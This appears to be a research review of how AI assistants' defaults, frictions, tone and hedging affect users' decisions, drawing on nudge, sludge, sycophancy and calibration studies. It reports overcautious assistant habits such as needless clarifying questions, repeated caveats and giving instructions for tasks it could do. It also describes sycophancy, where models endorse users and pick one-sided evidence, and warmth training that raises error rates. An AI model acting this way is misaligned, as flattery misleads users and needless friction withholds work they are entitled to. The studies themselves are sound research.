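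Maier and colleagues corrected the estimate for a broader group of nudges that includes defaults, and it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with an uncertainty range of 0 to 0.43. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the result was 0.23 and the data slightly favoured a real effect. It is reasonable to expect defaults to have larger effects than most nudges, but 0.68 is probably too high a forecast.

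Faunalytics' *Changing The Default Choice Should Be The Default Nudge* summarises a review of 78 nudges meant to reduce meat eating. Changing the default was the only type that worked, and it accounted for 12 of the 78. But the effect of a default can be small. In one experiment described in *Meaningless Means #2*, 39% of economists travelling to a conference paid a carbon-offset fee when they had to opt in, and 44% paid it when they had to opt out.

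In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the scenarios that Samuelson and Zeckhauser used in 1988 to show that people favour whichever option is described as the current one. They ran two experiments, with 311 and 316 Americans, and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the results that work. The effect clearly reappeared when people divided a budget, chose an investment or chose between college jobs, but not clearly when they chose the colour of a car.

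Pilli and Nallur later used their chatbot to test the three scenarios that held up, and only the investment choice showed no detectable effect. Xiao and colleagues' strong result for that choice makes it less likely that the scenario itself produces a weak effect. The conversation or the particular options may have weakened it. The choices in both studies were hypothetical, so the replication shows that the wording effect is real but not how large it would be if people's own savings were at stake.

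### Shrinking an estimate before using it

Most published experiments on assistants are much closer in size to the journal trials than to those of the nudge units. Someone writing a specification should therefore expect a striking result to overstate the true effect, and should reduce it before working out what it would mean for hundreds of millions of users. Maier and colleagues' *Rejoinder* uses a standard way of doing this, called shrinkage, which moves a new result towards the average of similar ones:

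shrunken estimate = *m* + *w* × (*x* − *m*), where *w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *s*²)

Here *x* is the new result, *s* is its standard error (the typical size of its chance error), *m* is the average of similar effects, and *τ* is the standard deviation of those effects. If the study is small, *s* is large, so *w* is close to 0 and the estimate is close to *m*. As the study grows, *w* approaches 1 and the estimate approaches *x*.

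To adjust the estimated effect of the bedtime texts, Maier and colleagues used their corrected figures for reminders and similar nudges, an average effect of 0.005 with a standard deviation of 0.117. Because the study had only 20 students, the estimate shrinks from 1.18 to 0.07.

The same calculation works for an assistant default. Suppose an experiment with 200 people, split into two equal groups, finds that a warmer tone shifts some decision by d = 0.40, with a standard error of about 0.14. If we take Kaiser and colleagues' corrected average of 0.063 and standard deviation of 0.129 as a rough guide, the estimate shrinks to 0.22. The same result from 20,000 people would stay at 0.40. Kaiser and colleagues' figures describe averages from whole meta-analyses, and single interventions vary more, so 0.22 is probably too low. It is still a safer basis than 0.40 for projecting the effect across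 all users.

The formula is least reliable for the rare default with a large effect. It usually assumes that effects follow a bell curve, but the nudge units' results were lopsided, so shrinkage will underestimate a truly large effect measured in a small study. A larger trial would correct this.

Choosing which average to shrink towards is harder. Letters about savings plans tell us little about how an assistant's tone affects people, and published experiments on tone may have the same selection bias as the journal trials. The nudge units could calculate a trustworthy average because they had kept the result of every trial, including the failures. A developer that kept the results of all its A/B tests could calculate a much better average for assistant defaults.

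## What do small frictions cost?

Most nudges try to change what people choose. A friction, such as an extra form, can change what happens even after people have chosen, because it comes between the decision and the act. Richard Thaler, the economist who helped make nudges popular, called the harmful kind of friction sludge, and told Quartz that its defining features are "friction and bad intentions."

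Cass Sunstein, Thaler's co-author on *Nudge*, defines sludge in *Sludge Audits* (2022) as any excessive or unjustified friction, whatever the intent behind it. That definition suits assistants better than Thaler's, because a model's habit of over-explaining may be unintended.

Researchers who study public services divide the burdens of using them into learning, compliance and psychological costs. Someone claiming a benefit has to find out whether they qualify, fill in the forms and put up with the stress or stigma. An assistant can impose all three on a user who wants a shorter CV. The user may have to work out which wording gets the assistant to edit the document instead of giving tips, then answer its questions, then read a lecture about honesty in job applications.

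Mills (2020), in *Nudge/sludge symmetry*, objects to the idea that nudges are good and sludge is bad. Making one option easier makes the others harder by comparison, so the same design is a nudge towards one option and sludge for the rest. In this relative sense, an assistant's offer to draft a job acceptance is sludge for turning the job down. Mills puts more weight on who designed the choice and how open they are about it. If that is right, deciding which frictions to remove requires asking what each one is for, as well as counting them.

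### A five-minute form

In *How sludge impairs the effectiveness of policy programs*, Grieder, Kistler and Schmitz (2025) measured the effect of one small friction in a free environmental advice programme in three Swiss cities. A consultant spends about an hour at a small or medium-sized firm and suggests ways to save energy and materials. During the experiment, the consultant also offered free items that would help, such as LED tubes, recycled paper and switchable power strips. The full set was worth 122.50 Swiss francs. The consultant explained each item and noted which ones the firm wanted.

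Every firm had the same visit up to that point. The consultant then placed the order for 86 firms, chosen at random. The other 87 received a web address, where they had to select the items, enter a six-digit voucher code and give a delivery address. Ordering this way took no more than five minutes.

Similar shares of the two groups had said they wanted at least one item (91.9% and 89.7%). About 92% of firms ordered when the consultant did it for them, but only 52% did when they had to use the website. The 40-percentage-point gap has a margin of error of about 12 points. Even the low end is far above the nudge units' average of 1.4 points.

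Some firms may have said yes only to be polite to the consultant. If so, the firms that went to the trouble of using the website should have wanted the items more and used more of them. In a follow-up survey, firms from the two groups reported using 89% and 87% of their items, but only 22 firms answered, so politeness could still explain part of the gap.

Grieder and colleagues also doubt that procrastination was the cause, because they accepted orders for at least eight months after each visit. That window rules out orders that were merely late, but some firms may still have kept meaning to order until they forgot, much like employees with no deadline for joining a savings plan.

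### Offers that are hard to refuse

Some companies add friction deliberately. Dark patterns are screen designs that confuse or pressure people into choices they would not otherwise make. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) told a representative sample of Americans that they had been enrolled in an identity-theft protection plan that would charge a monthly fee after a free trial. Everyone could decline, but declining took more effort for some people than for others.

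With a plain choice, 11% kept the plan. In the mild version, people chose between accepting, which was marked as recommended, and "Other options". To refuse, they had to choose "Other options" and then select the statement "I do not wish to protect my data or credit history". In this version, 26% kept the plan. The aggressive version added three screens of text with ten-second countdowns and a final request to confirm, and 42% kept it.

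In the aggressive version, 11% of people quit the survey, according to Strahilevitz's slide presentation, also titled *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, on the site of California's privacy agency. Counting them as refusals lowers the acceptance rate from 42% to 37%. The aggressive version also made people angrier, while the mild one caused no noticeable backlash. A company that watched only for complaints would have missed the mild version's effect.

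These designs combine extra steps with a recommendation and some loaded wording, so the rise from 11% to 26% does not show the effect of one extra click alone. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025), a field experiment that randomly varied cookie banners, comes closer to measuring that effect. It found that placing some options behind extra clicks strongly shifted people towards the options that were easier to reach.

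Luguri and Strahilevitz found that the mild version had more effect on people with less education, even after accounting for income. In their second experiment, with 3,777 people, dark patterns raised acceptance from 7% to 18% among those with no education beyond high school, and from 18% to 22% among those with a degree. Without dark patterns, the less educated group was much less likely to accept than the graduates, and the dark patterns removed most of that difference.

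In *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability*, by contrast, Zac, Huang and colleagues (2025) offered people a fictitious financial product and found no sign that income or education changed the effect of three dark patterns, though older people seemed slightly more susceptible to two of them. Their experiment was also more realistic in one respect, because people who accepted went on to a page that asked for their card details. Many stopped there, and two of the three designs lost much of their effect, so the extra step protected people by giving them a second chance to refuse.

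### When extra effort helps

Dykstra, O'Flaherty and Whillans (2025), in *The Buy-In Effect*, argue that effort can also help people stick with something they do want. In 2019, Oregon's transport department moved its carpooling service to a new platform and emailed 27,227 people who had stopped using the old one. About half, chosen at random, only had to set a new password. The rest had to re-enter their name, email address, home and work postcodes, and employer.

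The longer process cut the sign-up rate from 5.1% to 3.8%, a fall of about 25%. But over four months, people assigned to it averaged 0.091 carpool trips a week, compared with 0.034 for the others, which Dykstra and colleagues describe as 1.6 times more.

The total number of trips rose much less, from 4,311 to 5,106, or 18%. The weekly figure is larger because it divides each person's trips by the weeks since they signed up. Someone who joined in the last week and carpooled four times counts the same as someone who had carpooled four times a week since June. Trips also varied so much between people that the difference in totals is only about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. By eight months, the gap in weekly trips had shrunk to about a fifth of its earlier size.

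The total number of trips matters because the longer form may have filtered out less keen people. As Dykstra and colleagues point out, filtering alone could only have lowered that total. It didn't fall, so the form probably didn't reduce carpooling much overall, but the evidence that it made anyone carpool more is weaker than "1.6 times" suggests.

Their second experiment is more convincing. They paid 496 online workers to transcribe blurry Greek letters and invited them to do more the next day. Some could sign up with one click, while others first had to answer 15 questions about their experience of such work. Of all those assigned to the one-click version, 36% came back, compared with 50% of those assigned the questions. Reminder emails made no difference, so Dykstra and colleagues think the effort made the task seem more worthwhile rather than easier to remember.

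They expect extra effort to help under four conditions: the activity requires people to keep going after they sign up, taking part is voluntary, the effort is modest, and the effort is related to the activity. Neither experiment tested these conditions, but they fit the other evidence fairly well. Retirement saving doesn't meet the first because payroll deductions are automatic. The Swiss order form doesn't meet the last because typing in a voucher code has nothing to do with saving energy.

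### Friction in an assistant's replies

None of these experiments involved an AI assistant, but assistants have habits that work in similar ways. The closest match to the Swiss form is giving a user instructions for a task the assistant could have done. For example, a user might ask an assistant with access to their calendar to move a meeting, and the assistant might explain which buttons to press. Like the Swiss firms, such users have already made their decision, but some will never get round to moving the meeting.

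The loss is probably much smaller than 40 points, since the user is already at a screen and the job takes seconds, whereas the firms had to return to their task after the consultant had left. And sometimes instructions are what the user needs. A student learning to program may gain more from fixing the code than from receiving a corrected version, which is roughly the situation Dykstra and colleagues have in mind.

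Clarifying questions are harder to judge. "Which airport?" is a good question before booking a flight, because a wrong guess is expensive. A question is needless if the assistant would do the same thing whatever the answer, or if the user answered it last week. Cookie banners have the second problem, since every site asks again. Farronato and colleagues estimate that letting people choose once, in their browser, would help them far more than better banners. A 2026 summary of *Designing Consent* puts the benefit 150% above that of banning manipulative designs, though the exact figure depends on the economic model used to value people's time and privacy. The equivalent for an assistant would be a saved preference that the user states once.

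Repeated questions may also wear people down. *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?* (Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues, 2025) found that pestering people to accept an undesirable term was effective on its own. An assistant could have a similar effect if it asks "Are you sure?" after every refusal or keeps repeating the same closing offer.

Repeated caveats mostly add reading time, but they may also teach people to skip warnings, including important ones. They don't stop anyone from acting unless they come with a referral that sends the user to do something else first.

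Strahilevitz suggests that websites should make refusing something as easy as accepting it, except where hardly anyone would want to refuse. This rule carries over quite well to AI assistants. A user who is tired of caveats should be able to turn them off with one sentence, and they should stay off.

### Three seconds on a billion replies

Suppose an assistant adds the sentence "This is general information and may not apply to your own situation" to every reply. At about four words a second, it takes three seconds to read. Across a billion replies, that adds up to about 833,000 hours, or 95 years of nonstop reading. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, so it presumably sends more than a billion replies a week.

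The arithmetic is right, but it counts only the cost of the sentence. If the sentence occasionally prevents a mistake, it saves time too. It saves more than it costs when

*p* × *L* > *t*

where *t* is the time it takes to read, *p* is the chance that it prevents a mistake and *L* is the time the mistake would have cost. For a mistake that wastes an hour, three seconds of reading pays off if the sentence prevents one in every 1,200 replies. For a mistake that wastes ten hours, such as a badly wrong tax return, one in 12,000 is enough. If the mistake costs someone 1,000 hours of illness, the sentence only has to prevent about 833 of them in a billion replies to repay all 95 years.

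However, *p* is the chance that this sentence, in this reply, changes what the reader does, not the chance that the reply is wrong. The first warning about combining two medicines may well change what the reader does. By the eighth in the same conversation, the reader has already seen it seven times, so it takes almost as long to read and prevents almost nothing. Adding up all the copies hides this difference. A developer who looked at them separately could keep the first warning and cut most of the others.

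A time total can also be far too low when a friction stops people from acting. The 45 Swiss firms that used the website spent less than four hours on it in total. About 33 other firms had said they wanted the items but never ordered any, and the four hours don't include this much larger loss.

### How a sludge audit works

Sunstein wants firms and public bodies to run regular "sludge audits". The OECD's *Fixing frictions* (2024) describes how 16 governments tried this, using a method from the Australian state of New South Wales. (The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich countries that compares their policies.) Auditors follow people through a service step by step and record how much of a burden each step is.

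The OECD draws nine principles from these audits. To prepare, an organisation should first decide whether an audit is worth doing, then use a tested method, fit it to the staff available and record the results in a consistent tool. During the audit, the team should allow for people who take different routes through the service, check whether some groups have a harder time than others, and ask users instead of trusting its own assumptions. Afterwards, it should remove frictions and measure whether that helped. The last principle is to make such checks routine across the organisation.

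Besides time, the OECD counts four psychological costs, and each has a fairly natural counterpart in an assistant:

| Cost | In a public service | What to count in an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Outdated or unclear information | Words before the answer; times the user has to rephrase a request |
| Decision | Options that are hard to tell apart | Options offered; clarifying questions that make no difference |
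| Cognitive | Complicated requirements | Steps left to the user that the assistant could have done |
| Emotional | Stigma, stress, loss of autonomy | Complaints about lecturing; warnings repeated after the user has acknowledged them |

Some of these counts are easier to make for an assistant than for a government office, which can't process the same application repeatedly to see which questions on the form affected the outcome. An auditor can rerun a conversation with each plausible answer to a clarifying question and compare the results to see whether the question was needed. The question was sludge if, for example, the assistant books the same flight every time.

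Abandoned tasks are harder to count. A claimant who stops halfway through a form has not received the benefit, but a user who stops replying to an assistant may have given up or got what they needed. An auditor would have to ask some users which happened, or count only tasks with a visible result, such as a booking or a sent email.

Developers also need to measure how the effects differ between groups rather than assume it, because Luguri and Strahilevitz found an effect of education and Zac and colleagues did not. When developers test removing a caveat or a question, they need to count the mistakes that follow as well as the seconds saved. If an audit measured only time, deleting any warning would count as an improvement, even the first one about the two medicines.

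## Does an assistant's tone change what people decide?

Friction gets in people's way after they have decided, but an assistant's tone could influence them earlier, while they are still deciding. This effect is hard to test because an assistant that sounds more agreeable usually gives different arguments too.

It helps to separate a reply's manner (its wording, including warmth, flattery and formality) from its content (the facts, arguments and verdict it gives the user). In a reply about a job offer, "Congratulations!" is manner and "the extra pay outweighs the longer commute" is content.

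Sycophancy mixes content and tone. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for rating chatbots, has separate scores for uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Uncritical agreement is mostly a matter of content, while obsequiousness and excitement are mostly tone. Content and tone are easy to confuse. For example, "You did the right thing" sounds like comfort, but it is also a judgment that the user may act on.

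### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

The best-known experiments on sycophancy are about personal conflicts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or were planning to do. Their headline result is that the models did so 49% more often than humans. The 49% seems to be a difference in percentage points, because one of the human baselines is zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

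The human baseline is zero for the 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong, because Cheng and colleagues picked only posts where readers had blamed the writer. The models still took the writer's side in 51% of cases. For 3,027 more general requests for advice, the human baseline was 39% and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher. These rates exclude replies that neither endorsed nor criticised the user. This matters most for the general requests, where the median model's rate is based on only 885 replies.

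Cheng and colleagues tested how this affects people in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from the forum and read a single reply that either endorsed what they had done or told them they were wrong. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

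Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows the difference in ratings between those who received the sycophantic reply and those who received the critical one.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
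| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's supposed author | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were much smaller when the conflict was real. People know much more about their own quarrels than about a paragraph they have just read, so a chatbot's opinion probably counts for less. In the live chats, the effects were about d = 0.63 for feeling in the right and d = 0.26 for willingness to repair, calculated from the margins of error. With 400 people in each group, these estimates are fairly precise. The shrinkage formula, with the same rough figures for behavioural interventions as before, only lowers 0.26 to about 0.21.

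Some participants also wrote a letter to the other person. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who received the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received the sycophantic one.

### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann found what looks like the opposite. Their 30 tasks included investing money for a year, estimating a tax bill, choosing how many dull counting tasks to do at 25 cents each, and rating a policy that would raise both incomes and inflation. Most of the tasks paid real money. Participants in the two chatbot groups said which way they were leaning, then talked to the chatbot for two and a half to four minutes.

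Without a chatbot, the final choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The two sides moved toward each other by similar amounts (0.11 and 0.10), even though 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised supported the user's leaning.

The more sycophantic chatbot, with the extra sentence in its prompt, raised that share to 77%. It brought people only 0.03 standard deviations closer together than no chatbot did, a difference that chance could easily produce. So the extra sycophancy removed nearly all of the convergence but did not push people further apart than they would have been without a chatbot.

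Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 specialists in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot like ChatGPT would make people diverge. Only 10% expected convergence as large as the experiment found. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that asking about sycophancy first may have primed respondents to think of its dangers.

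The 0.22 estimate is probably a little high. Three of the tasks offered only two options, such as whether to cooperate with a partner. If nearly everyone who leans towards an option chooses it, any conversation that confuses people slightly will make the two groups look more alike. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in those three tasks with people's certainty about which option was best, the convergence fell from 0.21 to 0.13 in an otherwise identical analysis. But those tasks don't explain the whole pattern, since the estimates pointed towards convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks. People showed signs of moving apart only in how much they said they would pay for two bags of coffee.

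Convergence isn't always an improvement, because two people who disagree about how much to give a stranger may both be right about their own values. But on tasks with a correct answer, people who talked to the ordinary chatbot got closer to it by 0.12 standard deviations.

The ordinary chatbot also seems fairly typical. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models, including those behind the leading products in September 2026. All of them raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, but about three-quarters were less one-sided than the ordinary chatbot. Models have not become clearly more or less one-sided since 2024.

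### Why the results differ

Most of the disagreement comes from what each team compared. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that endorsed users with one that criticised them. The gap of 0.49 points in willingness to repair could have arisen because the sycophantic chatbot made people less willing, because the critical one made them more willing, or both. Without a group that talked to no chatbot, there is no way to tell. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral reply but found that people often took it as approval.

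Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment made a similar comparison between a more sycophantic chatbot and an ordinary one. The extra sycophancy left people with opposite leanings 0.18 standard deviations further apart. Both teams found that people stay closer to their initial leanings with a more agreeable chatbot than with a less agreeable one. Only Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment shows how either chatbot compares with deciding alone.

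A third set of experiments, on the political opinions of 3,285 people, included both kinds of comparison (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*). The first experiment, as Hedrih (2026) describes it in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, had 1,083 participants in four groups. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot that had no special instructions, another with a chatbot told to validate their views, and a third with a chatbot told to question them. The fourth group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people and a newer model, replacing gun control with abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

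Conversations with the validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the questioning ones had the reverse effect. According to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary, chatbots without special instructions had no effect. This fits their own results quite well, because in both studies the harm appeared when someone made a chatbot more sycophantic than usual. However, the validating chatbots moved people beyond their starting point, which Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot did not.

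The subject of the conversation may explain that difference and some of the gap with Cheng and colleagues' findings. A chatbot that helps with a tax bill can point out a rule or a calculation the user had missed. When a user asks about a quarrel, it has only the user's account. It could help most by describing how the other person might see the matter, but Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention this.

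Conlon and Schwardmann, however, found no significant difference between moral tasks and other tasks. But their moral tasks mostly involved anonymous strangers, so participants had no grievance to defend. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identities are at stake. The imagined disputes in Cheng and colleagues' first two experiments were also close to a worst case, because the team chose ones where readers had blamed the writer and GPT-4o had not.

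The gap between intentions and actions is a less convincing explanation. Someone who tells a researcher that they would apologise risks nothing, whereas most of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had money at stake. People's ratings may therefore exaggerate how many apologies a sycophantic chatbot prevents. But the difference also appeared in the letters, and it is hard to see why people who say they are less willing to apologise would apologise more.

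An experiment on real quarrels, with a comparison group that didn't chat with an assistant, would settle much of this. Until someone runs one, we can't conclude from Cheng and colleagues that people would be better off not asking an assistant about a quarrel. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants would have lost most of the chatbot's benefit if it had been more sycophantic, so their study doesn't show that sycophancy is harmless.

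The same difference in comparisons explains why the studies disagree about what users like. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones, and in the live chat they were 13% more willing to come back. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale. People seem to prefer agreement to criticism, but they don't seem to want more agreement than assistants already give.

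### Do people see through it?

Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learn to expect sycophancy and allow for it. If an assistant finds something nice to say about every plan, an experienced user learns very little from its praise but can still learn from the one objection it raises. In their view, sycophancy becomes a problem when an assistant is more sycophantic than its users expect. As evidence, they point out that people who used AI tools at least weekly converged more than less frequent users.

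Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show what happens to someone who doesn't make this allowance. They used a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which people see sets of three numbers and try to work out the rule behind them. Suppose the true rule is "any rising numbers", but a user suspects "even numbers rising by two" and thinks the two rules equally likely. Each example should change the odds like this:

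odds after = odds before × *p*(example | user's rule) ÷ *p*(example | true rule)

Here *p* is the chance of seeing an example that fits the user's rule. The top figure is 1 because every example will fit if the user's rule is correct. The bottom figure is 0.1 because perhaps one random example in ten would fit if the true rule is "any rising numbers". A random example that fits therefore multiplies the odds of the user's rule over the other one by ten.

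A sycophantic assistant picks examples that fit the user's guess. It would offer 8, 10, 12 whichever rule was true, so the example has a probability of 1 under both rules and shouldn't change the odds. A user who mistakes it for a random example becomes 91% sure of the wrong rule, and 99% sure after a second example like it, even though the assistant has said nothing false and hasn't flattered anyone.

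In the experiment, 105 people worked on the puzzle with an ordinary GPT model. Their confidence rose by 5.4 points on average (d = 0.24). This is a before-and-after change, so some of it may come from spending longer on the puzzle. Batista and Griffiths also gave some people random examples that fitted the true rule, so they had to deal with numbers they hadn't expected. They argue that the comparison with this group shows the harm done by selecting examples sycophantically.

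Other evidence suggests that people are not very good at spotting the slant. Rathje and colleagues' participants thought the validating chatbots were unbiased and the questioning ones highly biased. Cheng and colleagues' participants often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". People trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI rather than a person, but the reply affected their judgement just as much.

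People can recognise sycophancy when asked about it directly in a questionnaire. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, ratings of high- and low-sycophancy chatbots differed by d = 2.32, a very large difference. But someone who notices that a chatbot is fawning won't necessarily discount its arguments. They could allow for the praise and still take the chatbot's selection of facts at face value.

### Friendly wording or one-sided facts?

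Several of these experiments varied style and content separately. In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues wrote each verdict in two styles, one warm, informal and humanlike, the other neutral and machinelike. The style made no significant difference to how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The verdict itself also had about the same effect in either style.

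In their third experiment, with 1,183 people and three models (GPT-5, Claude and Gemini), Rathje and colleagues tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots agreed or disagreed by presenting facts, while others validated or disputed the user's view without any facts. One-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on how extreme and how certain people became. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

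Conlon and Schwardmann's results are consistent with this, though they are only correlations. The share of supporting considerations best predicted how much a conversation brought people together, followed by agreement and then flattery. They also looked for signs that flattery makes people more receptive to criticism, but found no evidence that the chatbot's objections had more effect in conversations with more support for the user.

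*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) used chatbots with identical instructions about tone and varied only whether they affirmed the user's views, stayed neutral or, in two of the studies, challenged them. Differences in tone instructions therefore can't explain the effect in the title, though that effect concerns how conversations with other people come to feel, not what people decide.

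In the most careful test of style, *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people with some stock market experience to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. Participants then discussed the companies with a chatbot and ranked them again. The chatbot argued for one of the six possible rankings, which the researchers assigned regardless of the participant's own. All participants heard the same evidence in the same order.

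For half of the participants, the chatbot matched its style to their score on a personality test. Extraverts, for example, got exclamation marks and emoji. The other half got a flat tone. Separately, for half of the participants, the chatbot tied its arguments to personal details such as their job, age, income and values. It might tell someone who cared about security that a company's steady profits suited a person who would rather own something that lasts.

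Tailoring the arguments raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35% to 59% and moved people closer to the ranking the chatbot was arguing for. Matching the style raised the share who changed their ranking from 41% to 53%, but the increase was no longer statistically significant after Rahman and colleagues corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. People who got the matched style ended up no closer to the chatbot's ranking than people who got the flat tone.

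Participants who heard tailored arguments did not think the chatbot was more intelligent, trustworthy or likeable, or that its advice was better. But they changed their rankings and reported feeling more influenced (5.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.5). A developer that judged a new default by user ratings alone would have missed the change in decisions.

Rahman and colleagues chose companies to be about equally attractive, which probably made the rankings easy to shift. Tailoring had no detectable effect on how likely people said they were to invest in each company, so it may have done more to settle near-ties than to make people want to invest.

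Tailoring an argument to the user is closer to changing what the assistant says than how it says it, even though the facts about the companies stayed the same. "This company pays a steady dividend" and "this company pays a steady dividend, which would help with your retirement in five years" give the user different reasons to buy. In the second, the assistant has done some of the user's reasoning, and it can choose which reasons to supply.

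This evidence shows that content changes decisions, but it does not establish whether manner does too. Rahman and colleagues' result for style is compatible with anything from almost no effect to about 25 more people in every 100 changing their ranking. Cheng and colleagues' experiment was larger, but it could still have missed an effect of 0.1 or 0.2 points on its seven-point scales. An effect that small would hardly matter to one person, but it could matter in total because a default reaches so many people.

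None of these experiments followed people for months, either. A warm manner makes people enjoy an assistant more, and people who enjoy it may consult it about more decisions. The content of its replies would then have more chances to influence them.

### When warmth changes the answer

Researchers can change the tone of a verdict without changing the verdict itself, but training a model to be warmer may change its verdicts too. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this on five models, including GPT-4o, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations, had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style while keeping the meaning and facts, and trained the five models on the rewritten replies.

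The models became warmer but also made more mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. On average, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The increase was largest for medical questions (8.6 points) and smallest for trivia (4.9 points). The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which doesn't match these averages and presumably describes the worse cases.

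To check whether any extra training might damage a model, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. The warm models also did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest one, which got worse at the knowledge test. The warm models' replies were somewhat shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the gap to 7.0 points.

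Warm models did especially badly when the user was vulnerable or mistaken. The gap between warm and original models was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France.

Ibrahim and colleagues asked the models each question with and without a user's wrong belief, to separate sycophancy from ignorance. Questions that a model gets wrong both times cancel out, leaving the answers that changed because of what the user said. On this measure, warmth made the models more sycophantic, although nobody had trained them to agree with users.

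One possible reason is that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, so a model that learns to write like them may pick up both habits. Ibrahim and colleagues regard this as an open question.

The experiments had no human participants, so they don't show that warmer models lead to worse decisions. That conclusion also depends on the other studies, which found that people respond to the content of what an assistant tells them. The models tested are also fairly old, and a more elaborate training process may avoid the problem. But it has also occurred outside the laboratory. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made ChatGPT too sycophantic.

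Asking for warmth in a system prompt had weaker and less consistent effects than training for it, but one model's accuracy still fell by up to 14 points when users stated wrong beliefs. A user who asks for a friendlier assistant may therefore also get a less accurate one. This is awkward for a specification like OpenAI's, which treats tone as a guideline that users can easily change and truthfulness as something firmer.

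The standard tests would not have revealed the problem, so a developer that makes a model's default tone warmer needs to check its accuracy again, using questions from people who sound upset or who have already got the answer wrong.

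## Does hedging change how far people rely on an answer?

A user who has no other way to judge an answer may decide whether to act on it or look it up based on a single "probably".

Ideally, an assistant's hedges would match how often it is right, which researchers call calibration. Perhaps 80% of the answers it introduces with "I'm fairly sure" would be right, and perhaps 50% of those it introduces with "I'm not sure, but". People could then rely on the confident answers and check the doubtful ones.

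An assistant can be perfectly calibrated and still leave its users unable to tell which answers are wrong. For example, it could say "I'm about 90% sure" with each of 1,000 answers and get 900 right. The table uses invented numbers to compare four ways of hedging those answers.

| Which answers get a hedge | Hedged answers that are right | Unhedged answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |
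| All | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | – |
| Half, at random | 450 of 500 (90%) | 450 of 500 (90%) |
| Mostly the doubtful ones | 90 of 170 (53%) | 810 of 830 (98%) |

Only the last row gives users a reason to treat one answer differently from another. If every answer has a hedge, a new user may learn from the first one that the assistant makes mistakes, but will learn nothing more from the rest.

### Hedges placed at random

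Kim, Liao and colleagues tested something close to the third row in *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024). They asked 404 Americans eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. One group had no AI help. The other three saw replies from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the eight replies were wrong. The first of these three groups saw no hedges. For the second, a random half of the replies began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". The third saw impersonal hedges instead, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

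People gave the same answer as the AI 80.9% of the time when it didn't hedge and 74.8% of the time when it hedged in the first person. Those who saw first-person hedges also got more answers right (72.8%, compared with 63.9% without hedges). Impersonal hedges had smaller effects, which were not statistically significant. People without any AI got 74.2% right, at least as good as the other groups, which is unsurprising because the AI was no more accurate than chance.

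It is odd that random hedges helped, since they carry no information about whether an answer is right. They may have helped partly by prompting people to check, because a search can supply that information. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for about 34% of hedged replies and 23% of unhedged ones.

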